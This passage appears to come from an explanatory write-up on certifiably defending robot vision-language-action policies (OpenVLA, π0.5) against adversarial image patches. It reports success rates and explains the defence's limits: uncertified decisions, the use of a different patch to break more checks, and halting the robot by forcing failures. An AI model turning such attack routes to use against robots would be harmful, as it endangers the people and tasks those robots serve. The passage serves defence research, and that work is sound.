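These are averages over the four LIBERO groups. OpenVLA's 94% is far above the roughly 75% the standard version achieves without an attack, so the retraining must have improved the policy in other ways too.

A certified rollout can still fail. The proof covers the robot's actions, and it guarantees task success only if every rollout with actions this close to the patch-free ones would succeed, which Lu and colleagues state as a separate condition. The patch-free actions also come from an image with two regions hidden, one of which may contain the cup.

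The right-hand column is not a guaranteed minimum either, because the certificate covers only decisions that pass the check, and a different patch could make more of them fail. The robot would then continue without protection. A developer could make it stop whenever a decision fails, but with the tolerance above, this might also stop as many as half of its clean rollouts. An attacker who only wanted to halt the robot would also succeed.

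The method also has to run the policy between 27 and 651 times for each decision, given the example's masks, which need 25 positions on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. In ten trials per condition on a real arm, π0.5 succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with one, and six times with both the patch and the defence. Only three of those six successes had a certificate for the whole rollout.
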